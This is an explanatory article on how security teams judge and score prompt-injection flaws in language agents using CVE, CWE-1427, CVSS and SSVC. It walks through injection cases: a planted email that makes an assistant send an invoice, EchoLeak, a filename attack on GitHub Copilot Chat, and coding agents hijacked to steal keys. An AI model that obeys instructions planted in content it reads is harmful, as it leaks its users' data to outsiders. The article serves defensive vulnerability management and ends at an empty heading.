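# Rating the Real-World Exploitability of Vulnerabilities in Deployed Language Agents

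## What is being rated, and by whom

Vulnerability rating means judging how serious a security flaw is, so that the people responsible for a product can decide what to repair first. Since 2005, the software industry has shared a scoring system designed for flaws in program code. A language agent is a product in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) reads outside content and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code shell. These agents have another kind of flaw, in which an attacker who writes some of that content can sometimes steer what the agent does next. Reports of such hijackings now go to the same security teams and public catalogues as reports of faulty code, and they also need severity ratings.

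### How an email can steer an agent

In an invented case, Ana runs a bakery and uses an assistant that summarises her inbox every morning. The assistant can read her mail and send mail in her name. One night a stranger sends her what looks like a question about a delivery. The middle of the message contains a request, addressed to any software that reads it, for a copy of her latest invoice. Ana never opens the message. In the morning she asks for her summary, and the assistant reads the overnight mail, writes the summary, and sends the stranger the invoice.

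This can happen because nothing in the model's architecture separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, as Schneier, Brodt and colleagues explain in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). The model receives the developer's instructions, Ana's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. A developer can mark the email as data and train the model to give such marks some weight. This makes the attack harder, but the architecture still doesn't enforce the distinction.

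Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the person using the product and types the text in, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, as it did in Ana's inbox. The US standards institute NIST (2025) points out that in many indirect attacks the victim is the product's own main user. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that makes a model break its own content rules, for instance by writing something the vendor has forbidden, and it needs no third-party victim. Schneier and colleagues also use "jailbreaking" for the step in an outsider's attack where the attacker's text gets past the model's refusals, so a vendor cannot tell from the word alone whether anybody has been harmed.

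David C prefers to think of the agent as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The stranger cannot send mail from Ana's account directly, but can trick the assistant into sending it.

### Two kinds of flaw

Suppose instead that Ana's invoices leaked because the program that stores the summaries never checks who is asking for them. An engineer can find the line responsible, add the check, and repeat the original request to confirm that it now fails. It will keep failing after that. Agents contain a lot of ordinary code with ordinary defects. NIST notes that AI is software and inherits many of the weaknesses of the traditional software supply chain.

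The stranger's email exploits the way the model responds to it. The code around the model worked as intended when it fetched the mail, passed it to the model and carried out the action the model produced. The model's response depends on a vast number of numerical settings that training adjusted together, so there is no single faulty line to correct. Many products also let the model choose each token partly at random, so the same email can succeed on one attempt and fail on another, and an analyst learns very little from one failed attempt. The vendor may also replace the model without changing the rest of the product, which may stop an old attack from working or allow one that used to fail to succeed. NIST warns that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that the result can change when attackers find new methods or the model becomes more capable.

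NIST compares the underlying problem with SQL injection, an attack dating from the 1990s in which text that a visitor types into a web page ends up running as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a cure, a technique called parameterised queries, which ensures that the database engine never interprets a visitor's text as a command. Language models have nothing equivalent and may never have it. Both accounts give the same cause, but they differ on what a developer will conclude from the comparison. David C's warning is more useful for anyone rating flaws, because a vendor that retrains its model may make Ana's problem rarer without ending it, and it would then be wrong to call the problem "fixed".

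### Severity, exploitability and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw is in itself. The stranger asked Ana's assistant for one invoice, but a different email could have asked for anything in the mailbox. David C advises rating impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct control of the agent's tools. On that view, severity depends mostly on what the vendor allowed the assistant to do. An assistant that could only display summaries might mislead Ana, but it could not send her documents to anyone.

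Exploitability is how easily and how reliably an attacker can use a flaw under real conditions. Flaws in agents often have one of these qualities without the other. The attack on Ana is very easy to attempt, because the stranger needs only her email address, not a password or a click from her. But if the assistant acts on only one such email in fifty, the attack is unreliable, and a rating that records only ease will overstate how serious it is for Ana alone, though perhaps not for a vendor with a million customers like her.

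Risk is the likelihood of exploitation combined with the harm it would do in a given setting. Ana's invoices list flour and eggs, and few people would go to any trouble to get them. If a law firm negotiating a merger installs the same assistant, severity and exploitability stay the same, but the risk rises because the mail is worth more and somebody has a reason to try. If the firm then stops the assistant from sending mail, the risk drops again, even though the vendor's product has not changed.

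### Names, scores and lists

A CVE record publicly identifies and describes one vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each vulnerability in the catalogue has a single record, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by type. Its entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, but according to its guidance, indirect injection and jailbreaking may belong under a different entry, so Ana's flaw might not be listed under CWE-1427. In November 2026, a public listing showed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, but that count is a poor guide to how many agents outsiders can manipulate.

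The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a fixed set of judgements into a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and anything above that as critical. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS, which adds points to a CVSS score.

Two further schemes, KEV and EPSS, concern attacks rather than flaws. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws with confirmed attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of scores. The user answers a few questions and arrives at an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the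 next routine update.

People misread CVSS more than any of the others. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". *Prioritizing patching* (Wixey, 2024) traces the history of the confusion by counting words in the CVSS specifications. "Risk" appears 21 times and "severity" three times in version 2, compared with three and 41 times in version 4. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, now uses its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) to advise against assessing risk from the basic score alone. The word "exploitability" also needs care, because in CVSS it means the ease and technical means of an attack, which is one component of severity.

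CVE-2026-123653, a record from November 2026, describes a prompt injection flaw in the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix and rates it under several of these schemes. VulDB, which issued the record, scored the flaw 5.3 under CVSS 4.0, 6.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.5 under CVSS 2.0, so its severity is medium or high depending on the version. CISA added answers to three SSVC questions: a demonstration of the attack exists, attackers cannot readily automate it, and a successful attack gives partial control.

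The same record shows that code defects and model behaviour are harder to separate in practice than in Ana's inbox. VulDB filed the flaw under CWE-1427 but could still name the function at fault, and the developers released a patch in version 2.53.0. Such a patch can close the path by which an attacker's text reached the model, but it doesn't change the model, which may still act on similar text that arrives by another path.

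### From finder to customer

The finder of a vulnerability may be an academic, a customer, a professional bug hunter or, increasingly, someone working with an AI system, and usually writes to the vendor first. Many vendors have a security contact or a bug bounty scheme that pays for valid reports. A finder who gets no answer can ask for help from a coordination centre such as CERT/CC, which sets out the options in *What is CVE?*. At this stage the finder uses the rating to argue for attention, and often for money, and needs evidence to support it. In a 2026 pilot for AI laboratories that use their own models to find flaws, the CVE Program asks participants for reproducible evidence and human validation. A missing check in code is easy to reproduce, but if an attack email works only one time in fifty, the finder has to send it many times and record how often it succeeds.

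The vendor then triages the report, making a first decision on whether it is valid, how severe the flaw is and how soon to act. Each company has its own triage rules. The rating determines which engineers have to interrupt their work. It may also determine the size of the bounty, so the finder may want a higher rating than the vendor does.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must assign a flaw an identifier before it can enter the public catalogue. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes version 4.0 of the program's rules, which gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to do so. That CNA is often the product's supplier, so a company whose agent has gone wrong may be the first to decide whether the failure receives a CVE identifier. If the supplier is not a CNA, the request goes to MITRE, a non-profit that acts as a CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers to hear from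 the supplier but will accept a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached.

The CNA that assigns a vulnerability's identifier usually also scores it. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), vendors and the analysts who write security bulletins normally set the basic CVSS score because they tend to know the product best. The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, used to give every submitted CVE its own severity score, even when the CNA had supplied one. NIST (2026) ended that practice on 15 April because its staff could not keep up with submissions, which grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. They analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Flaws in the KEV catalogue still get priority, and users can ask for a separate score. For most other flaws, the public may see only the CNA's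 score, even when the CNA is the vendor of the affected product.

The case of REMS, an OpsTree product, shows the whole route from discovery to rating. Neel Saurabh Kotnis found that a logged-in user could use direct injection to make the REMS chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions. The flaw became public on 20 September 2026. On 11 November the security company VulnCheck, acting as CNA, published a CVE record with a score of 5.3, and CISA added its SSVC answers the next day.

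The customer is at the end of the route and has too much to do. Wixey cites research in which the median organisation fixed 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month, and other work that found evidence of real attacks on only 2% to 5% of published CVEs. Customers use ratings to decide what can wait. FIRST expects them to adjust the basic score for current threats and for their own systems, which the law firm in the example could do but Ana almost certainly would not. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, customers may have no patch to install and may have to decide whether to take away one of the agent's tools or stop using the product for a while. The vendor needs to know how many customers the flaw could affect, a factor that FIRST places outside CVSS. Can one number or category meet all these needs?

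## Deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability

Before anyone can rate Ana's flaw under any of these schemes, someone has to decide that it is a flaw. A vendor that decides it isn't can close the report without scoring it, and its customers may never hear about the report. With faulty code, an engineer can compare what the program did with what its developers intended. That comparison is harder when a model acts on a stranger's email, because the vendor built the model to follow instructions written in ordinary text.

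### The CVE Program's test

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026; version 4.2.0, effective 25 August) set the test for entry to the public catalogue. Their definition of a vulnerability begins with a weakness that an attacker could use to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, it goes on to describe circumstances or conduct that let somebody break a security policy, whether that policy is stated or only implied. A reader can take the two parts as alternatives or as two descriptions of the same thing.

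The flaw that exposed Ana's invoice is a vulnerability on either reading. The invoice reached someone with no right to it, and a mail assistant clearly shouldn't send a customer's documents to strangers, even without a written policy against it. If Ana herself had coaxed the assistant into writing something the vendor forbids, that probably wouldn't be a vulnerability, because her jailbreak would break a content rule without giving anybody access to anything. CNAs should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system less available.

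Under the rules, a CNA also cannot base its decision only on the type of technology, and artificial intelligence and cloud services are named as examples. A vendor acting as a CNA therefore cannot refuse to assign Ana's flaw an identifier just because a model was involved, but it can still refuse because the finder has shown no harm.

Another rule covers defences that everyone knows are imperfect. Suppose Ana's vendor screens incoming mail for injected instructions, and a finder shows that some messages get through. Getting past the filter should not count as a vulnerability by itself, unless this kind of filtering is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor's implementation has a specific flaw. The theft of Ana's invoice should still count, because the invoice left her account, and the assistant's permission to send her mail made that possible. A vendor could stretch the rule too far by arguing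 that training a model to resist injection is also an imperfect defence, so every successful injection is only a bypass. A finder can avoid this argument by demonstrating the theft as well as the failure of the filter.

The rules favor assigning an identifier in doubtful cases. If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign one so that people can at least discuss the issue. When a supplier concludes that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but there is no equivalent rule for when a supplier concludes that it doesn't. The lack of a fix is also not a reason to refuse an identifier, which matters for flaws like Ana's.

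If a vendor rejects a report, the finder has to use the program's dispute procedure unless the flaw is already public. For a public flaw, the vendor's CNA has 72 hours to respond. If the CNA declines or doesn't respond, a Root (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must make the decision itself and, if an identifier is due, find another CNA to assign it.

The CVE Board (2026) discussed one such disagreement in January without naming the parties. A vendor did not consider a researcher's report a vulnerability, so a second CNA took the case to MITRE on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record. The discussion also raised a different interpretation of the 72-hour deadline, in which the period starts only once somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists, so a vendor cannot miss the deadline while it is still deciding.

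### Applications and models

Prompt injection does not appear in the CVE program's rules for recognising a vulnerability, but the program has been working on more specific advice. According to the security company Zafran, AI and vulnerability specialists formed the CVE AI Working Group in August 2024 to advise on which aspects of AI systems should qualify for CVE identifiers. By January 2025, the group was drafting a document on the program's position for the CVE Board to review (CVE Board, 2025).

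In October the group presented the CVE Board (2025) with a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and a flaw in which loading a saved model file can run code hidden inside it. The group's main point was that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Board members wanted precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

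The playbook does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Detailed notes from the CVE Program's July public forum on AI and vulnerability discovery contain no reference to it (CVE Program, 2026). CNAs have the group's general view but no worked examples of which injections qualify.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest public case for that view. NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it. For nearly all attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both, because the model is processing text as designed and other models are open to the same methods. It makes one exception, for a model whose training data somebody has deliberately poisoned, since users could identify and replace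 that particular model.

NVIDIA compares the model to a database behind a badly written website. If a visitor tricks the site into running a database command, the site is at fault for passing the command on. David C's objection that language models have no equivalent fix applies here too, but the agent's developer chooses which tools to attach. Ana's vendor could have built an assistant that reads strangers' mail but cannot send anything, so the flaw belongs to the mail product even if the model's behaviour causes it.

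So NVIDIA's argument does not justify an agent's maker in rejecting a report. It implies only that the record should be filed against the product instead of the model, since the product has a version number and a vendor who can change it. The argument is less convincing when the vendor can fix the problem only by switching to a newer model, because the old model was then at least part of the problem.

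One provision of the CNA rules, which concerns software in general, covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product. If there is a secure way to use the other product, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If there isn't, one identifier covers them all. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate identifiers. For language models, a single identifier would amount to an entry reading "language models can be tricked", which would give Ana's vendor nothing to act on. People still disagree about how safely anyone can build an agent on today's models, so the rule for uncertain cases favors separate records for separate products. The working group's emphasis on applications supports the same conclusion.

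### What CWE-1427 covers

Once a CNA accepts a flaw, it has to state its type or cause. The obvious choice for prompt injection is CWE-1427, which the Common Weakness Enumeration has included since 2024. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's directions.

According to the entry's mapping note, analysts should first make sure that the flaw involves "improper neutralization during prompt generation", meaning that the product put outside text into the prompt without making it harmless. A different entry may fit jailbreaks, or cases where the product drew on third-party sources that it should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect injection. The note doesn't list these other entries.

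Two analysts could follow this note and classify Ana's flaw differently. One might decide that the vendor failed to neutralise the stranger's email and choose CWE-1427. The other might choose a different entry, reasoning that the vendor should never have given a stranger's email to a model with permission to send mail. The main description of CWE-1427 doesn't settle the matter, because it lists external sources such as Wikipedia among the places malicious text can come from. VulDB avoided the choice in its record for DeepSeek-Reasonix by citing both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

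This uncertainty is one reason to be careful with the 29 records listed under CWE-1427. They show that CNAs have repeatedly accepted prompt injection as a vulnerability, so a vendor cannot maintain that the catalogue excludes it. Few people would dispute CVE-2024-3303, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only authorised people should be able to read, from the software development platform GitLab.

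The count is a poor guide to the number of vulnerable agents because it leaves out flaws that CNAs filed under other types, flaws that vendors fixed without a record, reports that vendors rejected, and flaws that nobody has found or reported. It also includes cases with no outside attacker, such as the REMS assistant that revealed its hidden instructions to a logged-in user. In a broader count, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 1.57% of them, or some 2,000, as relevant to AI, and about two-thirds of those as traditional software vulnerabilities.

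### Two disputes over Copilot

Vendors often decide whether to accept a report by asking if the attack crossed a security boundary, which separates what one party may see or do from what another may. In January 2026, cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft's Copilot assistant that the company had rejected because they crossed no such boundary. Russell reported that direct and indirect prompt injection could expose Copilot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide it. He also reported a way to bypass its restrictions on uploaded files and a way to run commands in its isolated Linux environment. The IT company TecnetOne describes the dispute on its blog, and the security site HackingPassion quotes Microsoft's reply that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

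Microsoft judged the reports against its "bug bar", its public criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. It found that the effects stayed within the user's own session and that nobody gained data or privileges they weren't entitled to. This is a strong answer to the report about commands, because engineers isolate an environment so that whatever runs inside it cannot harm anything outside. Russell would have needed to show a command escaping that environment. The answer also works for a user who tricks their own assistant into showing its instructions, since that user hasn't attacked anyone.

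Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs that Copilot accepted. He argued that if one company can block them, the problem lies in Microsoft's checks and cannot be an unavoidable limit of language models. The CVE definition also gives him some support. Microsoft chose to restrict uploads, a restriction made for security reasons is a kind of policy, and Russell showed that a user could violate it.

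Microsoft's reported reasons for rejecting Russell's reports rest on the absence of a victim. The comparison with Claude is good evidence that a vendor could do better, but it doesn't show that Copilot's behavior has a victim. According to TecnetOne, OWASP holds that exposing a system prompt matters when the prompt contains sensitive data or when the product relies on it to enforce security. Russell's reports would have been much harder to reject if he had shown either. Microsoft therefore has the stronger argument, with a reservation about indirect injection. If text in someone else's document can steer Copilot, the user is no longer the attacker, and Microsoft would need to ask what the document's author could gain.

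Other CNAs decide similar cases differently. VulnCheck assigned the REMS flaw an identifier for much the same outcome, reasoning that the exposed instructions would help an attacker prepare further injections. Unlike Microsoft, VulnCheck was not judging its own product. Neither decision plainly breaks the CNA rules, which let each CNA judge what an implicit policy means and whether the evidence is sufficient.

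Microsoft does accept reports of prompt injection in Copilot when an attacker can use it to steal data. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft Partner* describes an attack that the security company Varonis built from three flaws, one of them a prompt injection. None was very worrying alone, but together they allowed data theft. Microsoft assigned the chain CVE-2026-42824, rated it critical and issued a patch. Someone who had reported only one of the flaws might have received the same answer as Russell.

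The other dispute involves both an outside attacker and a victim. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack on a programming assistant in the Visual Studio Code editor. The attacker puts text for the assistant in the name of a file in a shared project. If a developer downloads the project and asks the assistant for anything, the assistant may run a program the attacker left there and send a file's contents to an outside website. The attack did not work on every attempt, and some of the actions needed the developer's approval.

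Tenable, a security company, first contacted GitHub, which Microsoft owns, on 9 July 2025. GitHub wanted the report through a bug bounty platform that Tenable could not use, so Tenable submitted it to Microsoft in August. Microsoft's requests for a video then went unnoticed in its reporting portal for several weeks. On 3 October Microsoft replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, an editor feature that asks users whether they trust a folder before letting code in it run. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October and published its report with a medium severity rating and a note that no solution would follow.

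Microsoft argues that the boundary exists and the developer chose to open it. A folder of code can contain programs that do damage when someone runs them, with or without an assistant, which is why the editor asks whether the developer trusts the folder. If every harm that follows a mistaken "yes" were a vulnerability in the editor, Microsoft could never finish fixing it. The CNA rules offer some support, since CNAs should not treat well-documented changes by an authorised user as vulnerabilities.

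Tenable argues that the developer did not agree to what happened. Developers routinely open unfamiliar projects to read or repair them, and trusting a folder enough to work on it is different from letting its author instruct their assistant. The approvals don't help much if, as Tenable points out, developers click through them quickly and running a setup program looks normal. The CNA rules also support Tenable's position, because under them CNAs should treat default settings that produce surprising security behaviour as vulnerabilities.

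Tenable's report is stronger than Russell's because someone other than the user gains something. A rater could narrow the disagreement further by checking what the same trusted folder can do with the assistant switched off. If it can run the attacker's program without the developer doing anything, the assistant adds little risk and Microsoft is right. If the developer would otherwise have to start the program by hand, the assistant has removed a step that protected them, and Workspace Trust does not fully answer the report.

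Vendors also have a practical reason to insist on a boundary. At the CVE Program's July forum, participants described a flood of reports written with AI, including many that showed no security impact or ignored what a product was designed to trust. Some had seen reports increase tenfold or more. Even incorrect reports now often look professional, so a triage team cannot sort them by appearance and needs a rule for rejecting them.

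### Accepted flaws without a public record

A vendor can acknowledge a flaw without assigning it a CVE identifier. OpenAI, a CVE Numbering Authority for its own products, generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). Its policy also excludes jailbreaks and false statements by its models, which people can report through other channels.

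Distinguishing software from servers makes sense because customers have nothing to install when a company repairs its own servers, but they may still need to know about the flaw. If Ana's assistant ran on the vendor's servers, she would want to find out whether it had sent out other documents before the repair. The CNA rules recommend disclosure and an identifier when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when others need to act or assess their own risk. OpenAI's "generally" allows for such cases but lets OpenAI decide when to disclose. A CNA is not allowed to assign identifiers to flaws that will stay private, so a flaw the vendor keeps private usually gets no record.

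Some agent flaws stayed out of the catalogue even though customers had software to update. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Each agent read text that outsiders could write on GitHub, such as the title of a proposed code change, and Guan used that text to steal passwords and access keys. All three companies paid him, and Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent as critical. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, though Anthropic did add to the security section of its documentation. Customers who had pinned an older version got no alert that it was vulnerable, and vulnerability scanners had no record to match. The argument about hosted services doesn't cover these flaws, which should have had identifiers under the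 CNA rules' recommendation.

AI companies are now making more of these decisions. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who manages vulnerability coordination at CISA, called for AI companies to be "better represented" in the CVE Program (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July. A company that is a CNA for its own products knows them well and can publish a record on the day it releases a fix. Like other suppliers, it also decides first whether a reported flaw in its products counts as a vulnerability.

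Outsiders have sometimes made that decision instead. In April 2026, VulnCheck published a record for a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that could let an attacker run commands through a malicious file path. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* marks the record as "Disputed", which signals a disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

AI companies can also become CNAs for flaws that they find in other people's software. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which runs for an initial six months, they may not assign an identifier when the product's supplier is itself a CNA. They also may not assign one if attackers could reach the flaw only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support or that has no real-world importance. This condition requires them to judge actual use in the first decision, whereas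 the general rules mainly concern impact.

Even when a flaw gets a record, the record may contain little information. When NIST stopped routinely adding its own severity scores in April 2026, it also stopped trying to analyse every record in the National Vulnerability Database. It now prioritises flaws in critical software and those in the KEV catalogue. The rest stay in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority", without the product lists and other details that NIST's staff used to add. NIST moved its backlog of unanalysed records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it invites users to request an analysis by email. A flaw in an assistant from a small company that sells to bakeries would probably fall outside the priority groups, and its record might never contain more than the CNA originally wrote.

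## Scoring an agent flaw with CVSS

Suppose Ana's vendor has accepted the report and the flaw has an identifier. An analyst, usually at the vendor, then scores its severity. The analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, called base metrics, by choosing one of two to four permitted values for each. A published calculation turns the answers into a CVSS score. Version 3.1 has eight base metrics and version 4.0 has eleven. Some describe how an attacker would use the flaw (exploitability), and the rest describe the damage (impact).

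Under FIRST's rules for version 3.1, the score reflects a reasonable worst case. The analyst assumes that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the product well, including its default defences. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, the analyst scores the product as if it were in that configuration. Ana's assistant is therefore scored as able to send mail, even if many customers have switched sending off.

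### Reaching the agent

Attack Vector records how far away an attacker can be. For Ana's assistant the value is Network, since the stranger could have written from anywhere. An agent that runs on its user's computer is harder to classify. In Tenable's attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, the attacker's text arrived as a file name in a project that the developer downloaded. FIRST classes an attack as Local if it depends on tricking someone into opening a malicious document, and a downloaded project is much like such a document. But if the assistant had fetched the project from the internet by itself, an analyst could defend rating the attack Network. In version 3.1, choosing Local over Network cuts the exploitability part of the score by about a third.

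Privileges Required records what access the attacker must have before the attack. The stranger needed none, while the REMS attacker had to log in first, which counts as Low. The metric covers only the attacker's own access. Ana's assistant can read her whole mailbox, but that access is scored under impact.

Under CVSS 4.0, an account that attackers can set up for themselves generally doesn't count as a privilege. Aonan Guan's attacks on coding agents required writing on GitHub, which anyone can do with a free account, so Privileges Required would be None. If the agent read a document that only a company's employees could edit, the rating would be Low, even though the text would hijack the agent in the same way.

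### Attacks that work only sometimes

Attack Complexity is the hardest metric to apply to an agent. In version 3.1, Low means the attacker "can expect repeatable success". High means success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so the attacker must put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack before expecting it to work.

Suppose again that the assistant acts on only one such email in fifty. One analyst could rate Attack Complexity High, because the model's output is partly random and the stranger can't control that. Another could rate it Low, because nothing unusual has to be true of Ana's account and sending an email fifty times takes almost no effort. FIRST doesn't give a success rate at which Low becomes High, so both analysts are following the specification.

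Version 4.0 splits this question between two metrics. Attack Complexity now covers only the security measures that an attacker has to get around, and FIRST excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally from the way a product runs. Its value is Present if, for example, the attacker must win a race condition, where two operations have to happen in the right order by luck, and may need several attempts against the same target. A model that follows the instructions in one email out of fifty is a similar case, so the second analyst's argument for Low is no longer enough to score the flaw. The analyst can choose Low for Attack Complexity and still record under Attack Requirements that the attack is unreliable.

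Under the narrower definition, attack complexity is High when the attack depends on evading a security technique. Most vendors now train their models to resist injection or filter what the models read. If these defenses count as security techniques, nearly every successful injection is High, including one that works every time. But FIRST also describes Low as requiring no target-specific circumvention, and an email that gets past the same filter unchanged in every customer's account fits that description too.

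Neither version of CVSS can record how unreliable an attack is. An attack that works half the time has a success rate a thousand times higher than one that works once in two thousand attempts, yet both can be rated Present in version 4.0 and High in version 3.1. No other base metric in version 3.1 can record the difference.

### What the victim has to do

User Interaction records whether anyone apart from the attacker has to take part. Its only values in version 3.1 are None and Required. The assistant read the stranger's email only because Ana asked for her morning summary, so a literal reading gives Required. But Ana asks for a summary every day, knows nothing about the stranger and never opens the message, so the stranger only has to wait. An analyst who thinks the metric is about persuading a victim to make a mistake will choose None.

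Version 4.0 fits Ana's case better because she can choose Passive, which covers limited, involuntary interaction in which the user does nothing to undermine the product's protections. One of FIRST's examples is visiting a website altered to show malicious content. Active covers deliberate steps, such as accepting a security warning, and would suit the parts of Tenable's attack in which the developer had to approve an action. None covers attacks that need no action by a user. If Ana's vendor automated the summary to run at seven each morning, the rating would change from Passive to None, although the stranger's email and the model would be the same.

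### Which system suffers the damage

In version 3.1, the analyst rates Scope as Changed if a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority, and this raises the score. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism, such as an application or operating system, that sets and enforces who may access what. Version 4.0 drops Scope, and the analyst instead rates the damage separately for the vulnerable system and for any "subsequent systems" beyond it.

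Agents blur this boundary because they hold credentials for other systems. FIRST treats two components as one system if one of them serves only the other, like a smart speaker's dedicated database. Ana's mailbox doesn't serve only her assistant, since she can also read her mail on her phone. A mailbox run by another company is clearly a subsequent system. But if her vendor sells mail and assistant together, an analyst could call the whole product one vulnerable system, and the theft would score differently even though Ana had lost the same invoice.

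The 2025 flaw ShadowLeak involved two separate systems, an agent run by OpenAI and a mailbox run by Google. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker's email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a user's Gmail inbox to an outside website. CVSS 4.0 handles such a case well, but it combines all damage outside the vulnerable system into a single set of ratings. An agent that exposes only a company's mailbox can therefore receive the same High rating as one that also exposes payroll and customer records.

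Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability measure the damage. Confidentiality is High if the attacker obtains all the data, or obtains part of it and the loss does direct, serious harm. It is Low if the attacker can't control which data they get or the amount is limited. One bakery invoice looks Low, and Ana's whole mailbox looks High. FIRST tells analysts to stop at an outcome they are confident an attacker could achieve, whereas David C would have them assume the attacker controls the assistant's tools directly. A finder who has stolen one invoice and a vendor who doubts the model would hand over a hundred can therefore disagree in good faith. They would learn more by testing a larger theft on a dummy account than by rereading the definitions.

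Integrity covers unauthorised changes to data. Deleting Ana's mail would count here rather than under Availability, which concerns the loss of the service itself. A summary that an attacker has influenced is less clear, because one analyst may count it as altered information and another may count only changes to stored mail.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. As SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains, an attacker could exploit it by sending an employee an email, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot would find the email, follow its instructions, and send private information to the attacker's server. The attack had to get past several defences,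 including Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.

The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May, and took five months in all. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought this was unusually long, partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers were affected.

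The CVE record went public on 11 June 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, contains two CVSS 3.1 assessments, one by Microsoft and a separate one by the US National Vulnerability Database, which still routinely scored new records at the time.

| Base metric | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network |
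| Attack Complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required | None | None |
| User Interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| **Base score** | **9.3 (critical)** | **7.5 (high)** |

The two assessors disagree about Scope and Integrity, and the record doesn't include their reasons. Microsoft's answer on Scope seems better to me because the mail and documents that Copilot reads don't exist solely for Copilot. Someone who sees Microsoft 365 as one product would find that answer less convincing.

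 The database's answer is defensible if a single Microsoft sign-on system governs access to all of them.

Their agreement on the other exploitability metrics is more surprising. SecurityWeek describes the attack as needing no user interaction, but it begins when the victim asks Copilot a question, so a literal reader of version 3.1 could rate User Interaction as Required. Low complexity is easier to justify in version 3.1, because the analyst assumes the attacker knows the default defences. In version 4.0, the same defences would be a reason to choose High. Neither column shows how often the attack worked.

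### The arithmetic behind the scores

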